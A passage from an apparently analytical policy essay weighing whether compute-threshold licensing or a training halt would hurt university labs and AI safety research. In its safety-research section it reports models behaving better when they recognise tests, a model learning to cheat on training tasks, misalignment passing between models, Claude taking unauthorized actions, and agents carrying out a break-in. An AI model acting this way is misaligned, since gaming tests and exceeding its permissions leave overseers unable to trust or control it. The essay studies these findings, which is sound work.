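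The number of operations used in training is also a poor guide to what these models can do. Ettinger and colleagues report that a reasoning version of Ai2's model answered about 81 per cent of the questions correctly on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. Apertus 70B scored 0.3 per cent, despite using about six times as many operations. This is partly because Ai2 trained its model at length to reason step by step. The Swiss team behind Apertus also had a different aim, and devoted about 40 per cent of its pre-training data to languages other than English, covering more than 1,800 languages in all. A public project meant to serve speakers of neglected languages could therefore be banned because of its size, even though its model would be no use to anyone looking for a dangerous one.

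### What computing power academics have

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent sizeable survey. It covers 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Only about one paper in six stated how many chips were used, so the team also questioned 229 first authors, most of them academics. The median accepted paper used four chips, and the median project lasted 123 days. Of the papers, 13 per cent dealt with pre-training, 36 per cent with post-training, and nearly half with running existing models.

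A project like that would rarely need approval, even under the strictest proposal. The papers most often mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, which has about a third of an H100's speed. Four A100s training one model for all 123 days, at 40 per cent utilisation, would perform about 5 × 10^21 operations, half of what MIRI's draft allows without approval.

The survey probably makes academics look better equipped than they are, because projects never started for lack of chips produce no papers. It is also biased in the other direction. For 140 papers, the team could compare the number of chips stated in print with the number the first author reported using, and 46 per cent of these authors reported more, often because they had left some experiments out. The mean was 46 chips and the median was four, so a few groups use far more than the rest.

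Surveys from 2024 gave a similar picture. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, who could typically use four chips for days at a time. About 85 per cent had no budget for renting cloud computing power, and 17 per cent pre-trained their own models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. The sample was small, and the team recruited it by word of mouth and on social media. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, an overview from November by Allen and Taufer (2026), still relies on it, which suggests that nobody has collected much better data since.

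The runs that would need a licence mostly take place on large shared machines. Klyman and colleagues note that the University of Texas at Austin planned to buy 600 H100s, which could reach 10^24 operations in about seven weeks. The Swiss national system that trained Apertus has 10,752 similar chips. Provision elsewhere is uneven. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) reports that 63 of 102 German institutions have their own computing cluster. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that Australian institutions had an average of 355 chips per 1,000 active users in 2024.

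Allen and Taufer report that the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot supported about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71 per cent of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023. Public computing resources have so far helped well-equipped universities more than others. If these resources grow, more academic groups will be able to train models large enough to need a licence.

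### What moves the line

A threshold fixed in a statute will apply to more university work each year, because chips improve. Four H100s in place of four A100s would perform 1.7 × 10^22 operations over the same 123 days, so the median project could exceed MIRI's threshold for approval without using more chips. The Olmicro figures imply that 128 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips do slightly more work in a day than 300 H100s.

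By Khandelwal and colleagues' figures, an A100 cost about $19,000 and an H100 about $30,000 in 2024, so the H100 gave roughly twice the speed per dollar. At the rental price that Ettinger and colleagues use, $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^22 operations costs about $14,000, which many research grants could cover. A run of 10^24 costs about $1.4 million, and one of 10^25 about $14 million.

Better training methods let a lab get the same result with fewer operations, so it can do more research below a fixed limit. They also help everyone else, including the people the limit is meant to stop, which gives the regulator a reason to lower it. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and believes the recent trend is faster. At the threefold rate, a regulator who kept lowering a limit of 10^25 operations to match would reach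 the size of Olmo 3's training run in two years, which is less time than a doctorate usually takes.

How easily the threshold can change depends on who controls it. Under the risk-evaluation bill, only Congress could approve a different definition, while MIRI's draft lets the parties to the agreement change the thresholds. A university signing a four-year cluster contract would want to know which runs will still be legal in the fourth year.

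The rules for counting a training run's operations can matter as much as the threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that a statute would have to answer: whether a run that crashes and resumes from an earlier snapshot counts twice, whether a failed experiment counts, and whether a lab should include the operations another model used to write some of the training text. A company can pay specialists to argue over such points, but a small lab would probably take the most cautious reading and train a smaller model.

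### When fine-tuning counts

The European Union already has a rule for whether the operations used to train a model count towards a later fine-tuning run. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the operations used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models in the most heavily regulated class and a third of 10^23 for the rest.

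The one-third limit is generous for large models. A third of the Apertus total is about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which would occupy all 300 of Princeton's H100s for seven months. A student who fine-tunes Apertus with 10^19 operations uses less than 1/200,000 of the limit. The limit is much easier to exceed for small models. Pythia's one-billion-parameter version took about 1.8 × 10^21 operations, and four H100s could perform a third of that in less than five days. The guidelines avoid this problem because they generally treat a model as general-purpose only above 10^23 operations. A licensing law that copied the fraction without the minimum would place the greatest burden on researchers with the smallest models.

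California's SB 53 adds the compute used for later fine-tuning to the compute used for the original training when it measures a model against its threshold. Read literally, this might make a student a frontier developer for spending an afternoon fine-tuning an open-weight model that was already above the threshold. The consequences in California would be limited, because the heaviest duties apply only to developers with high revenue. But a law that used the same definition and required permission before training could stop much of the academic research on the most capable open-weight models.

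MIRI's draft would let people keep using models that predate the agreement and post-train them with up to 10^23 operations. Nearly all academic fine-tuning would fit within that limit, but reinforcement learning might not. After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips. That would come to 1.6 × 10^23 operations at 40 per cent utilisation, or about 10^23 at 25 per cent. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at a problem and only part of it adjusting the model. Whether Ai2 would have broken the rule depends on whether generating the attempts counts as training.

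### What compliance costs a small lab

Some of the work of complying with a licence is the same however large the run. Someone has to read the rules, write the safety plan, keep records, secure the weights and answer the inspector's questions. No government has yet issued a licence of this kind, so the table compares two invented budgets. The lab has a professor, two postdoctoral researchers and five doctoral students. Its annual budget of $800,000 covers $660,000 in pay and student costs, $100,000 for computing, and $40,000 for travel and publication.

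| Annual cost | Eight-person lab | Large AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance and security staff | $75,000 (half a post) | $20 million (50 posts) |
| Lawyers and applications | $20,000 | $5 million |
| Outside testing | $25,000 | $10 million |
| Secure storage and records | $10,000 | $5 million |
| Total | $130,000 | $40 million |
| Research budget | $800,000 | $10 billion |
| Share of budget | 16% | 0.4% |

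The company pays about 300 times as much as the lab, but the lab pays a share of its budget that is 40 times as large. If a doctoral student costs $80,000 a year, the lab's payment would otherwise cover one student for a year and most of the cost of a second.

A low threshold would bring in smaller runs, for which compliance costs the most relative to computing. For a run of 10^22 operations, the lab would spend $130,000 on compliance, nine times what it would spend on computing. Ettinger and colleagues value the 56 days of computing behind Olmo 3 at $2.75 million, so the same $130,000 would have added about 5 per cent. For Apertus, at the same price per chip-hour, it would have added about 1 per cent.

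The requirements could be much lighter than those assumed in the table. If an application meant a standard form and two weeks of a postdoctoral researcher's time, it would cost the lab about $4,000, or 0.5 per cent of its budget. MIRI's draft would require the training code and an estimate of the operations, which a well-organised lab would already have. But if a licence required proof that a foreign intelligence service could not steal the weights, few universities could provide it at any price.

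European estimates also vary widely. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission expected a company to spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, for a total of 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. But a supporting study led by Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies estimated that a company without a quality-management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A university lab is more like a company without such a system. Both sets of figures are forecasts for firms that sell AI for uses such as recruitment, so they show only the likely scale of the costs.

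The best evidence on the measured effects of regulation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in 2018. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies by how much they sold to Europeans. Profits fell by about 8 per cent at companies exposed to the law, and by nearly twice as much at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half.

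The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, with only modest relief for small ones, whereas most proposals for licensing AI training have a size threshold. Studies of the GDPR are therefore good evidence about the small groups that a licence would cover, but weak evidence that licences would harm small groups in general, because most would fall below the threshold.

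A company can pay for compliance out of general funds, but an academic usually needs a grant first. Allen and Taufer point out that the money universities recover for research administration does not cover time spent on unsuccessful proposals. The National Science Foundation funded 19 per cent of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26 per cent. If reviewers required a licence before awarding a grant, at that success rate about four in five applicants would have paid for one they might never use. If reviewers did not require one, a lab could win a grant and then fail to get the licence it needed to use the money.

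### How long a review takes

MIRI's draft allows 30 days for a decision, about a quarter of the 123 days that the median project lasts in Hao and colleagues' survey. A six-month review would take longer than the median project itself. Even a 30-day review would have taken longer than the extra three weeks of reinforcement learning on Olmo 3.

A doctoral student who trains three models in three years and waits 90 days for each approval spends a quarter of the degree waiting, though she can write papers or analyse earlier results in the meantime.

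Scientists are already used to waiting for permission to use large public computers. Twelve of the German clusters require most users to submit a proposal for peer review, while nine accept a simple request. The main American allocation programme approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through competitive review. If officials reviewed the licence application while the computing centre reviewed the proposal, licensing might add almost no delay. If they reviewed it afterwards, a team could lose part of its allocation while waiting, since computing centres normally grant time for a fixed period.

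Waiting for approval would be entirely new only to researchers who own a few dozen chips and can start a run whenever they like. Some of them would need approval under a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, but none would under 10^25 FLOP.

### Do licences entrench the largest companies?

Opponents of licensing argue that these costs would protect the companies that can afford them. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to the first detailed licensing proposals, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that strict licensing of models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build them, which might make the world less safe. The economist George Stigler made a more general version of the argument in 1971, proposing that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out.

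There are two claims here, one about effects and one about motives. Evidence from the GDPR gives some support to the first. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent after the law took effect, while concentration among those suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Websites tended to drop smaller suppliers and keep Google. Klyman and colleagues add that large technology companies are among the best-funded lobbyists in Washington, so they are well placed to influence the details of any new rules.

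The claim that AI companies want licensing in order to shut out rivals has looked weaker since Sam Altman turned against mandatory approval. But a company can benefit from a rule it opposed, so his change of position is little evidence of what licences would do.

The usual reply is that a high threshold would exempt small groups. Ball and Ramakrishnan develop this argument furthest. They would regulate companies instead of models, with an illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on frontier research and development. They argue that this would exempt start-ups and reduce the pressure towards concentration. It would also need revising less often, they say, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They point to SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill, which initially set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Critics objected that this would cover more and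 more developers as computing became cheaper, and the drafters added a condition that training must also cost at least $100 million.

This reply is largely convincing for universities, since even the Apertus run would have cost only about $12 million at $2 per chip-hour. A threshold of 10^25 operations would protect them less reliably, and one of 10^22 would hardly protect them at all. The strength of the small-group exemption as a defence of licensing therefore depends on the threshold and on whether officials could lower it later.

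A high threshold could let capable models be trained without a licence. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came close to the frontier when it appeared in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. That is fewer than Apertus used, so any limit on operations alone that covered DeepSeek's model would also have covered the Swiss one. A spending trigger would spare the Swiss universities, but it might miss a company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. MIRI would accept the harm to research because it thinks the alternative could be human extinction, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules that first help governments learn how serious the risks are. That difference largely explains their disagreement about thresholds.

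The argument about entrenchment also depends on licensed companies continuing to move ahead. A pause on training runs above 10^25 operations would prevent them from doing so through larger runs. Apertus used about two-thirds as much computation as the largest new run that anyone in the United States could lawfully start, and public consortia would be closer to the legal limit than they have been to the frontier for years. The companies would keep their existing models and their much larger supply of chips, so the gap in ability would remain, but larger training runs would no longer widen it.

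Entrenchment among universities gets less attention and seems harder to avoid. Allen and Taufer looked at 146 of the most research-intensive American universities. In states that have historically received little federal research money, the median university spent $6.1 million a year on computing research, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. At universities with few administrators, professors do the paperwork themselves, often on top of heavier teaching loads. If academic work did need a licence, a university that already employs lawyers and security staff could spread their cost over dozens of projects. A college with one AI lab would have to pay for them out of that lab's budget, or join a larger university's project as a junior partner.

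## Whether compute limits would hold back safety research

Some of the research on making AI safer involves training models. Opponents of compute limits therefore argue that a limit would hold back the very work that reduces the danger. For this to be a decisive objection, five things would have to be true:

1. Useful safety research needs models at or near the frontier.
2. Researchers need to train such models, not only run them.
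3. A limit would catch that training.
4. No other kind of access would replace it.
5. The loss to safety would outweigh whatever safety the limit gained.

Each of these can be partly true, and the answer may differ between a limit of 10^22 operations and one of 10^25.

### Who makes the argument

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) makes a well-known case that a pause in AI development would hold back safety research. Belrose, who then led research at EleutherAI on how models arrive at their answers, argues that alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend) depends on feedback, in which researchers build a system, watch it misbehave, correct it and try again. She says a pause would break this loop by "forcing researchers to exclusively test ideas on models like GPT-4 or weaker", which she thought researchers could already align fairly well.

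Her main evidence is the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when, she writes, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They theorised, argued on internet forums and ran toy experiments, and she thinks most of the results did little to help align modern systems. She expected a pause to bring another such "winter". She also predicted that safety projects would need government approval, which would slow them as the Food and Drug Administration slows medical research.

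Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons for studying the largest models. The most serious problems might arise only in systems with near-human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Researchers also need to know how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to prove it. The argument suits a company that sells access to such models, but Anthropic acknowledged the risk that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

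By 2025 the argument also drew on some AI companies' hope that advanced models would do much of the alignment research themselves. A limit would then deprive the field of these models as researchers as well as subjects of study. Scher and colleagues reply in MIRI's draft agreement that no company has published a detailed plan for automating the work, that early systems might not be trustworthy enough to do it, and that building more capable ones would mean taking the risk the research is supposed to remove. The LessWrong post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* makes the more modest claim that alignment may be unable to advance further without more advanced AI. *Why I’m not doing PauseAI* goes further, predicting that a halt would reduce alignment to "purely philosophical" work.

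Anthropic, which was founded partly to do safety research on frontier models, has moved some way towards the other side. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes a company statement of 4 June 2026 in favour of having the option to slow or pause frontier development, partly so that alignment research could keep up. According to The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), the company thinks this would work only if several companies in several countries stopped together under rules that everyone could verify. The shift is only partial, because the company's 2023 essay already allowed for a "near-pessimistic" scenario in which the right course would be to halt progress and work on safety.

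### What small and older models have revealed

Two of the most discussed safety findings of 2025 took very little computing power. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. The models then gave hostile or dangerous replies to questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and that it did not appear when the code was secure or when the data presented the insecure code as educational. If an example averages 500 tokens, fine-tuning the Qwen model once takes about 6 × 10^17 operations, or less than half an hour on one H100.

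At first the effect seemed to occur mainly in large models, but later work found it in small ones too. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it in a model with half a billion parameters by improving the training data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each fine-tuning run took 20 to 75 minutes on a single chip. They found that bad behaviour spread more readily to prompts for the same kind of task, such as giving advice, than to prompts on the same topic, such as medicine. Further training on good answers to almost any task nearly eliminated the misbehaviour. A company that found this problem in a much larger model would want to try that remedy first, though it might not work as well.

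Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered the other effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, then fine-tune a "student" model on the teacher's responses to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. The student then tends to show the same trait. This happens most consistently when both derive from the same model, although later researchers found some transfer between different models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so testing only for the original trait can miss what they learned.

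Misaligned behaviour can pass from a teacher model to a student model in the same way. This matters to companies because they often train models on other models' output. Askin and colleagues cite related evidence from a company's production training, where a model had learned to cheat on its tasks. Filtering out the cheating episodes did not remove the misalignment that followed.

### What they have not revealed

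Some behaviour seems to appear mainly in the newest models. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested and was far more aware of its situation than earlier models. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes the test less informative. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI's o3 model, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during reinforcement learning. Evaluators who see only the finished model can miss such a change, because a behaviour that was visible halfway through training may no longer be visible by the end.

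Researchers disagree about how test awareness develops in smaller models. Chaudhary and colleagues (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, 2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that awareness rises smoothly with size. If so, researchers could measure it in small models and predict it in large ones. Manek (*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, 2026) tested 11 models, with more sizes from each family, and disputes this.

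Manek compared a model's average internal activity on prompts that looked like tests with its average activity on prompts that looked like real use, then used the difference to tell the two kinds apart in 400 new examples. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For Google's Gemma 2 models, the score fell from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. For the Qwen models, it rose, fell and then partly recovered with size.

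Manek also asked the models directly whether each example was a test. The two Qwen models with the strongest internal signals, at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than chance. Small models may therefore be good enough for developing a detector, but they can't show how a capable model behaves once it detects signs of a test. Sorting examples on request is also much easier than recognizing a test unprompted and changing behavior in response.

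The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a clearer case. It took hundreds of agents with serious hacking skills, and nobody could have observed it in a model with 7 billion parameters.

Other safety research needs a model above some minimum size, which is a much weaker requirement than needing a frontier model. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares many models, concludes that a model's safety depends mainly on post-training and not on size alone, but that models below a certain size may be unable to generalise safety principles.

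Belrose's prediction can also be checked against later events. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations. If governments had banned larger runs in September 2023, developers could still have trained the Qwen models in these studies and DeepSeek-R1, which is much better than GPT-4 at mathematics. Researchers would still have had models stronger than GPT-4 because training methods improved, but they would probably have missed some of what they learned from o3.

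The evidence suggests that research on how the most capable systems deceive, cooperate or recognise tests needs those systems, while much other safety research does not. This is a narrower claim than the premise raised by a commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, who pointed out that if alignment research needs larger models, any slowdown is bad, even an effective one.

### Research that has to train from scratch

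Manek only had to run models, while the work on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning required fine-tuning. But neither method can show how a model would have turned out if it had been trained on different data from the start.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether removing dangerous biology from the training data could keep an open-weight model from learning it. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests instead, but this leaves the knowledge in place, and anyone who downloads the model can undo the refusals with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

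Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, one using all the text and the others using filtered versions. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 terms associated with dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the team removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the total in the main phase of training. In another, they used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restored those it classed as harmless. Even the most compute-intensive filtering took less than 1 per cent of the operations used in training.

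The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons, leaving out those that other models could answer without seeing the question. The unfiltered model got 43 per cent right and the filtered ones about 34 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards had withstood.

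A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put into the prompt, and attackers who combined this with fine-tuning defeated every defence the team tried. The models were also weaker than other open models of their size.

Each run used about 2.3 × 10^22 operations by the usual formula. The team reports 3.1 × 10^22 because its software repeated some calculations to save memory. MIRI's draft would require advance approval at either figure, while a threshold of 10^25 would not affect the project because it is more than 300 times higher than both. One run took about five days on 128 H100s, so a 30-day review could have lasted six times as long as the run, though the team could presumably have applied for all its models at once.

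The conditions of approval might be a bigger obstacle than the wait. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would check that approved runs use only permitted methods, such as those on a whitelist. If a new way of filtering data counts as a new method, the team would have needed officials to accept it before anyone had shown that it worked.

O'Brien and colleagues want to see larger and more capable models trained this way, to find out whether the protection holds as models grow. There is some reason to hope it does, because an earlier group reached similar conclusions with models of up to half a billion parameters and much weaker attacks. But MIRI's draft would forbid a training run as large as the one behind Olmo 3. Anthropic's point that researchers need to see how methods change with size therefore has some merit even for models well below the frontier.

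Some studies that train models from scratch are smaller. Askin and colleagues pre-trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, about 120 million parameters, on artificial data so that they could control everything it learned. They found that including more bad examples in pre-training could make later misbehaviour spread more widely.

### What the thresholds would catch

Interpretability research can use a lot of computing power without training a language model. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a fairly simple network that breaks this activity down into separate features, some of which match recognisable concepts. The team used more than 6 × 10^22 operations, over a fifth of the number used for GPT-3, and published the results for other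 researchers to use. That averages about 1.5 × 10^20 operations per autoencoder, so the project would need approval under MIRI's draft only if the regulator counted all the autoencoders together. The regulator would also have to decide whether a sparse autoencoder counts as an AI model.

The table compares these studies. The figure for Cloud and colleagues is for one student model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 10 million tokens.

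| Study | Models | Operations used in its own training | Result | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manek | 11 open models, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | None | Test awareness does not rise smoothly with size | No approval needed |
| Cloud and colleagues | 7 billion | About 4 × 10^17 | Traits pass to a student through unrelated data | No approval needed |
| Betley and colleagues | 32 billion | About 6 × 10^17 per run | Training on insecure code causes wider misbehaviour | No approval needed |
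| Askin and colleagues | 7 to 14 billion | Under 5 × 10^18 per run | Misbehaviour follows the task more than the topic | No approval needed |
| *Gemma Scope* | Over 400 autoencoders for reading Gemma 2 | Over 6 × 10^22 in total | Public tools for interpreting models | Approval if the total counts |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion, from scratch | 2.3 × 10^22 per run | Filtered models resist relearning dangerous biology | Approval |
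| Schoen and Nitishinskaya | OpenAI's o3 | Unpublished; probably over 10^25 including pre-training | Mentions of being tested rise during training | Forbidden if new |

Only the work on o3 would come close to the Sanders-Casar threshold of 10^25. Most of the others would not need approval even at 10^22.

But the table leaves out the operations that others had already used to train the original models. Alibaba trained the models behind the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on about 18 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Betley and colleagues then fine-tuned the finished model with less than a millionth as many. MIRI's draft would allow their experiment but forbid anyone to train a new model like the one they used. A limit at that level would hardly affect most academic safety research in its first year, but researchers would have to work with older and older models.

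### Small experiments also make AI more capable

Capability research does not always need much computing power either. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, identified 36 improvements to pre-training used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a machine with eight chips. A quarter of the improvements took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

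A group with no more than eight H100s could have done about half of the 36, as could a group limited to the number of operations used to train GPT-2. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts GPT-2's training at around 10^21 operations, a tenth of the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval.

This is encouraging for safety researchers, because if so many of the methods behind a leading model came from experiments that a university group could afford, small-scale work can matter a great deal. But it also suggests that a compute limit alone would not stop AI from becoming more capable. Small groups could keep finding ways to get more out of each permitted operation, and developers could use those methods in every run below the limit. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow this progress dramatically, which is why MIRI's draft also restricts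 some research topics.

Anyone who argues that a compute limit would cripple safety research but not stop capability research has to explain why safety research depends more on scale. One plausible explanation is that a developer can test a faster training method on a small model by measuring how well it predicts text, whereas a researcher studying how models deceive their overseers needs a model capable of deception. But the difference is only partial, because capability researchers also need large runs to find out which ideas are worth keeping. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments disappoint in large ones.

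Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute the improvements took to develop, because papers often leave out failed experiments. The figures also exclude post-training and the unpublished methods of closed companies. Small experiments may not be enough for long. The number of operations used to develop an improvement grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding improvements that needed almost none. If that growth continued, the median would reach about 10^24 operations by 2028. MIRI's ban would then start to slow capability research directly, and safety research too if its compute needs grew at the same rate.

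### Studying models that others have trained

Supporters of a halt reply that researchers would still have plenty to study, because existing models would stay in use. Scher expects that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving theirs.

Researchers' own choice of models supports this reply. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Manek et al., 2026) used Qwen models from 2024, although much newer ones were free to download. Many questions about the older models remain open. If frontier models stopped advancing, academics could also finish a careful study of a leading model before a new one replaced it.

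Whether existing models would stay available depends on how the law defines what it bans. Researchers who study deception need models that deceive, and sometimes train models to do so. The Sanders-Casar ban on precursor traits could harm their work more than any compute limit.

The most capable models are also mostly closed. Paid access lets outsiders question a model and sometimes fine-tune it, as Betley and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but it doesn't let them examine the model's internal activity or earlier snapshots. The company can also change the terms. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of Anthropic's June 2026 release, describes classifiers that pass requests related to frontier model development to an older, weaker model. Anthropic had first said that it would alter such requests without telling the user in a narrow set of cases, but it dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after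 a strong reaction. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records a correction to how it described these safeguards. Experiments on how to train safer models could plausibly set off the same classifiers. A secret change would be worse for researchers than a visible switch to a weaker model, because it could ruin an experiment without anyone noticing.

Outside evaluators could learn much more by working inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that they test models at intermediate stages of training, as well as after release. If the companies agreed, evaluators would get the kind of evidence that revealed o3's growing awareness of tests. During a halt, though, they would have no new frontier runs to watch and would have to rely on whatever snapshots the companies had kept.

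A law could also exempt safety evaluations from its limits, though most would hardly need an exemption because they involve little or no fine-tuning. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/8,000 of what MIRI's draft allows for post-training.

An exemption for safety research is much harder to write when an experiment needs a frontier-sized training run. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^26 operations on filtered data, to see whether the method in *Deep Ignorance* still works at that size. The model might be safer than its rivals, but it would also be a new frontier model that the company could profit from. Belrose considers alignment and capabilities "almost inseparable". One of her examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models both less harmful and far more useful. An official could not easily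 tell a safety run from a commercial one by its stated purpose.

### Would a halt give safety research more time?

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how hard alignment will be, so governments should prepare for a long halt. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

The years before 2020 are a poor guide to what researchers would do during a halt now. Belrose's account of those years suggests that researchers might waste the time, but the field was tiny then and had no capable language models to experiment on. A halt in 2027 would leave it with many. For the same reason, the prediction that research would be purely philosophical seems wrong, unless a law also took existing models away.

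Actual pauses provide a little evidence. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic stopped some training to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments in which its models work. The pause gave engineers time for a specific job, which is easier than solving an open scientific problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies had to use the additional time for "serious preventative controls", which he thought were still missing. A compute limit would not by itself fund safety research or require anyone to do it.

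The time a halt gains also depends on who joins it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else reached the frontier. If the United States stayed paused after a Chinese lab caught up, American safety researchers might be able to study the most advanced systems only from outside, or not at all.

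Ending a halt safely could be difficult too. Belrose assumed in 2023 that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years. After ten years, a developer could then buy 16 times as much for the same money. If governments lifted the limit all at once, models might improve too suddenly for safety researchers to keep up. A commenter on *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* replies that if alignment research turned out to need more advanced models, governments could let capabilities rise slowly.

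In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a supporter of pausing reports an August 2026 conversation with antra, a contributor at Anima Labs. Antra thinks politics would make a pause virtually impossible to end. Antra also expects somebody to break any ban on training within three or four years, because AI is useful even to people who use it in secret. The conversation left the supporter more wary of a pause. There is little evidence to settle these informal political forecasts.

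### How the argument fares at each threshold

The argument that compute limits would hold back safety research mostly fails for universities and non-profit labs if the threshold is 10^25 operations. Their safety research either needs no training or uses hundreds of times fewer operations than that, provided that the law counts only the operations they use themselves. The argument would be much stronger if the law also counted a model's original training, as California's does. It is also stronger for safety teams inside the largest companies, because some problems show up only while a new frontier model is in training.

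MIRI's ban at 10^24 would affect more of the outside research. It would rule out the larger experiments O'Brien and colleagues hope for and stop the supply of new open-weight models of the kind academics fine-tune. Between 10^22 and 10^24, researchers would face delay and inspection, and the whitelist could affect their work more than the delay. Below 10^22, the compute rules themselves would not restrict research.

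Whether these losses outweigh the gains depends mainly on how dangerous the present course is. Belrose wrote in 2023 that alignment was "doing pretty well", so in her view a pause would sacrifice good research for little benefit. MIRI, which expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone can align it, would accept far greater losses. The July break-in makes Belrose's optimism harder to share, but it also strengthens the case for studying the newest models closely. A limit enforced by most of the leading countries could give safety researchers extra years, though they would have to work on older models. A limit in the United States alone would restrict American researchers just as much but gain perhaps six months, so the objection is much harder to dismiss in that case.

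## Limits on research topics, publication and open models

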